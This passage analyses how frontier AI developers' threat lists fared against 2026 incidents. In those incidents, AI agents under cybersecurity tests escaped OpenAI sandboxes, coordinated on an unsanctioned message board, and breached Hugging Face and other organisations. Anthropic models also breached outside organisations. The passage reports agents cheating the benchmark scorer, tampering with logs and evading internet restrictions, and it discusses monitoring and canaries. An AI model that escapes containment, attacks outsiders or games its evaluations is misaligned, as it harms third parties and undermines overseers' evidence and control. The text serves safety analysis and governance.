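Companies could also redact or anonymise their private information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. This protects the main conclusions if METR judged relevance correctly, but a seemingly minor detail about how a company uses its agents might have helped another reader recognise a new attack route. METR also says that its need for good working relationships affected some decisions, including how hard it resisted redactions. It left out some unflattering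 claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

In other respects METR was more independent than before. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the 2026 reviews of its reports, but did not. The four companies had no right to approve the Frontier Risk Report as a whole. They received a draft one week before planned publication, and METR made only minor changes in response to their comments.

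## The 2026 agent incidents as a test of the lists

An incident can show that a threat list is incomplete more conclusively than a reviewer's argument can. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. Both companies had already published accounts of the risks they were guarding against, so readers can check whether those accounts included what happened.

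### Two sets of break-ins during testing

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments that should have kept them off the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents escaped, guessed that the AI company Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks, and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

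Hugging Face suffered most of the harm. The agents obtained credentials and some internal data, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of the company's infrastructure. They also misused an account at a company that OpenAI doesn't name, and took over a customer's application on the cloud service Modal. The agents attacked OpenAI's research infrastructure too, but OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

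Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' behaviour over a total of six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs.

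OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked. The difference matters for a threat list because stealing answers is a kind of cheating, while attacking a scorer undermines the evidence that a developer uses to judge its models. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, from the following month, names attacks on "assurance infrastructure" as a possible risk pathway.

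Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations in misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. OpenAI's agents had defeated existing controls, whereas the Anthropic breaches were partly due to how the tests were set up.

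### What the lists had named

A reader has to consult several documents to find out which threats OpenAI had considered before the incident. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, reserved the term "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Nothing in OpenAI's account of the break-in suggests harm on that scale, but OpenAI said its safeguards also address many smaller harms.

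In May 2026, two months before the attack, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applied the company's risk assessment to externally deployed models. The framework covered internal models only "in some cases", for risks that result from circumventing oversight. It would cover a research model under test only if OpenAI regarded the test as one of those cases.

The purpose of the sandboxes matches the incident more closely. OpenAI says it designed the network controls to address unauthorised outbound activity, prohibited destinations and poor visibility into what a model did on the network. It had therefore listed the first part of the pathway, an agent reaching the internet without permission. But it describes the coordination between separate tests as "unexpected", so its list apparently didn't include agents helping one another to escape.

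At the time, Anthropic's lists were the eight pathways from February and the six from April. None of them covers harm to third parties during testing, such as an attack on an uninvolved company. The self-exfiltration pathway requires the weights to leave Anthropic, and the pathway for research sabotage at other AI developers concerns developers that use Claude. In the April report, Anthropic anticipated that a model might take misaligned actions to get past obstacles in difficult tasks, which is close to what OpenAI's agents did. But Anthropic expected the worst results of such behaviour to be self-exfiltration or a rogue internal deployment.

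| Level | OpenAI's incident | Anthropic's incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome: damage to an outside organisation | Too small to count as severe harm | No listed pathway leads to it |
| Pathway: a model under test attacks outsiders | Partly named, because the controls addressed unauthorised network activity | Not named |
| Attack route | Cooperation between agents in separate tests was unexpected | The pathways did not mention misconfigured tests |

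Greenblatt's 2025 ranking included this outcome as its seventh and last priority, preventing egregious side effects such as hacking outsiders. He thought reasonable monitoring would probably make this easy. OpenAI's experiments partly support him. In preliminary tests, an automatic reviewer from its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The product's usual instructions and software could also reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But OpenAI wasn't using those protections in the evaluation. A developer that followed the ranking would have listed the right threat but might still have given it the least attention.

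### The assumption that tests are isolated

Tests appear in safety arguments mostly as a source of evidence, and less often as a possible source of harm. In Clymer and colleagues' control argument, for instance, a model fails proxy tasks and the developer concludes that it can't carry out the corresponding attack during deployment. Mylius likewise analysed only what happens after deployment, and placed the internet outside his system. Anthropic's pilot report listed 13 claims on which its conclusion relied, but none was that its test environments were isolated.

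These choices concern what safety engineers call the system boundary, the line between the system under assessment and its surroundings. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, warns that the safety argument will not address some risks if the designer draws this boundary too tightly. A boundary around the finished product leaves out testing. Drawing it around each sandbox includes testing but leaves out the services the sandboxes share, and OpenAI's agents communicated and escaped through a shared service.

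Tests can also be more dangerous than ordinary use. Besides reducing the safeguards, OpenAI gave some of the agents far more reasoning time than its customers can get, to measure their maximum ability. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the message board. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. In October, the UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) similarly described risks as "emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

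Some of the danger came from the tasks. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the benchmark's creators have said that some may be impossible. These unsolved tasks make up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Comparing the rates for the two groups gives:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to come up on the board. An analyst could have found this danger through a hazard analysis. If the diagram had included "assign a task" as a control action, the analyst would have had to ask what happens when the company assigns the wrong task, and an impossible task is a fairly natural example. This is easier to see in hindsight, and the analyst would still have had to guess that an agent stuck on such a task would look for help from other agents and then from another company's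 servers.

### An omission or a harm outside the claim

A developer could say that the 2026 incidents don't count against its safety argument. OpenAI's framework concerned severe harm, and Anthropic's reports catastrophic or significantly harmful outcomes. If a company promises only that its models won't cause a catastrophe, a serious but limited break-in doesn't violate that promise. A list that covered every smaller harm would also be very long, and the worst threats might get less attention.

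This defence works for the outcome but not for the pathway, because agents that escape from a test could go on to do something much worse. For catastrophes that begin with an escape:

P(catastrophe) = P(escape) × P(catastrophe, given an escape)

Suppose a developer had put both probabilities on the right at 1%, for a total risk of 0.01%. If it raises its estimate of the chance of an escape to 50% after an incident, the total rises to 0.5%, fifty times the original estimate, although no catastrophe has occurred.

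The developer might reply that the incident should also lower the estimated chance of catastrophe after an escape, because the agents that escaped were only trying to do well on a test. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious. But to cancel the increase, that chance would have to fall from 1% to 0.02%, and one incident is too little evidence for so low a figure. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to ask whether an agent would have been willing to do worse in other circumstances, which would help to estimate this chance.

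OpenAI concludes from the incident that organisations should stop assuming in their threat models that a sophisticated cyberattack needs continuous human direction or will be constrained by the limits of human attention. But it also attributes the agents' misbehaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents.

That description makes the pathway sound less likely than the evidence suggests. In May, agents in other OpenAI training runs had already left notes for one another, reached the internet without permission and used exposed Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI also found that probing of the surrounding infrastructure became more common during one of the research model's training runs. Anthropic's breaches show that a model under test could harm outsiders without the combination seen at OpenAI. The better reading is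 that the damage fell outside the claims about catastrophe, but the incidents exposed pathways and attack routes that those claims should have taken into account.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped the evaluation and shut down the research model and related models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI later suspended reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also extended monitoring to all training and evaluation that uses tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring should produce an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert indicates a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false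 alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

Some of these changes, such as removing vulnerable shared services, address the particular routes the agents took. Others do not require a list of routes. OpenAI's new architecture is designed to stop a compromise of any single workload, service or machine from spreading, even if it happens through an undiscovered flaw.

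New omissions still appeared. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* describes an agent that got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions in September and queried a public chatbot, after which the company paused training on its most capable models. OpenAI was well aware of the pathway by then but had missed another attack route. In November, OpenAI concluded that it should train frontier models with no live internet access and "should not rely on sandboxing alone". Its red-teaming now includes attempts by models to contact agents they should be isolated from, a threat that was hard to overlook after the July incident.

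### Anthropic's higher rating and unchanged list

Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Anthropic also said it postponed initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, according to *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) from the Greek technology outlet InfoCom. This delay is harder to interpret because Anthropic said the reasons were independent of any security incident.

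The incidents also contributed to Anthropic's decision in August to raise its rating of misalignment risk to "low", even though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". This is consistent, because more doubt about an argument raises the estimated risk even if its conclusion stays the same and nobody has identified a mistake in it. Suppose the risk is 0.01% if Anthropic's arguments are sound and 1% if they contain a serious mistake. With a 1% chance of such a mistake, the overall risk is about 0.02%. With a 10% chance, it is about 0.11%, more than five times as high.

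The incidents changed the rating but not the list of eight pathways, none of which is an attack on outsiders. If a model's naturally emerging misalignment led to a catastrophe through such an attack, the harm would belong to R(other), which only Claim 7 addresses. Anthropic would have had good reason to add these attacks as a ninth pathway, because it had seen its own models take the first steps in one. It could then have said which safeguards apply to models under test and how reliable those safeguards are.

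### OpenAI's proposal for training safety cases

On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed making the safety argument while a model is still in training, well before release. Such an argument would have covered the May training runs, in which agents first used a shared service to leave messages. OpenAI's guidelines consist of technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents.

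The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* divides the technical safeguards into alignment training, containment and monitoring.

| Subject | What OpenAI recommends |
|---|---|
| Alignment training | Clean up training tasks, penalise attempts to exploit the environment, and track whether models recognise tests |
| Containment | Have models from the training run attack the sandboxes, the infrastructure around them and every service the model could touch |
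| Monitoring | Watch for misaligned actions as they happen, alert a person on call and pause the affected run automatically |
| Records | Store transcripts of the agents' activity where nobody can alter them |

The instruction to test every service the model could touch is the most useful for completeness. It gives the red team a rule for making its list, much as a diagram does in a hazard analysis. An engineer can compare the list with an inventory of services and see whether any services are missing. The result still depends on the inventory, and a model may find a connection the engineers didn't know about.

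*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that under the operational part, several senior managers would review each safety case and any one of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of a run would be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews would reflect this. A veto helps only if a reviewer notices a problem, and reviewers who read the same document may all overlook a pathway it omits.

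OpenAI also wants developers to be able to trace where a misaligned model's outputs have gone, for example into the training data or grading of other models. This covers the ordinary transfer of bad tendencies from one model to the next, which Anthropic excluded from its pathways in April.

The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they exclude internal and external deployment. This limit is significant because the July break-in happened during an evaluation, and a later test could go wrong in the same way. OpenAI's monitoring rules do cover evaluations. A developer that wrote a separate safety case for each stage would still need to check that the cases together covered every activity. Mowshowitz thinks full implementation would be "miles ahead" of current practice but doesn't know whether it would be enough.

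### Omissions that leave no visible incident

OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face while investigating attacks on its own infrastructure, not by monitoring for attacks on other companies. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Three days later, an alert led OpenAI to investigate agents that were attacking its infrastructure. Those attacks had not contributed to the break-in, but during the investigation OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials, and the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident. The connection might have taken much longer to find if Hugging Face had kept worse records or the agents had not attacked OpenAI's infrastructure.

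Some staff had seen earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop. Incident response leaders did not grasp the messages' significance even after the agents' activity had brought down an internal service in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. An event can therefore be in the logs for weeks before anyone recognises it as evidence of a threat missing from the list.

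An omission from a threat list can also come to light without harming an outsider. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI suspended access and built new evaluations from those failures. But someone had to notice them, and less obvious ones may have been mistaken for ordinary work.

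Suppose a developer's threat list has ten omissions. Five would cause conspicuous harm, such as break-ins, and each has an 80% chance of being discovered within a year. The other five are quiet, such as subtle research sabotage, and each has a 5% chance. On average, the developer would discover four conspicuous omissions and 0.25 quiet ones, so about 94% of its discoveries would be conspicuous even though half the omissions were quiet. If it used past incidents to decide where to look next, it would concentrate on break-ins and neglect sabotage.

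The searches that follow an incident can reinforce this bias. After July, OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs using methods it had improved to find the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. That is a sensible way to find similar cases, but it is less likely to reveal a different kind of threat. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also asked the outside investigators, METR and Redwood, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and June.

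The agents were also unusually easy to understand. OpenAI says their written reasoning was highly explicit about attempts to deceive the scorer, and that none of the attempts it observed altered the records its monitors see. OpenAI might not have observed an attempt that did alter them. InfoCom reports that OpenAI has also found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, so a lack of incidents may become less reassuring over time.

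Developers can make some omissions from a threat list easier to see. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes guidance that three US agencies issued in October for training and testing highly capable agents. The agencies define a control incident as significant uninstructed action that compromises the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An agent that crosses a boundary meets this definition whether or not anyone has listed the harm it might cause. The agencies encourage developers to report near-misses and to plant canaries, decoys that reveal when an agent has gone where it shouldn't. A canary might have exposed the agents that left OpenAI's sandboxes, but it wouldn't expose one that stayed inside and did its safety research badly.
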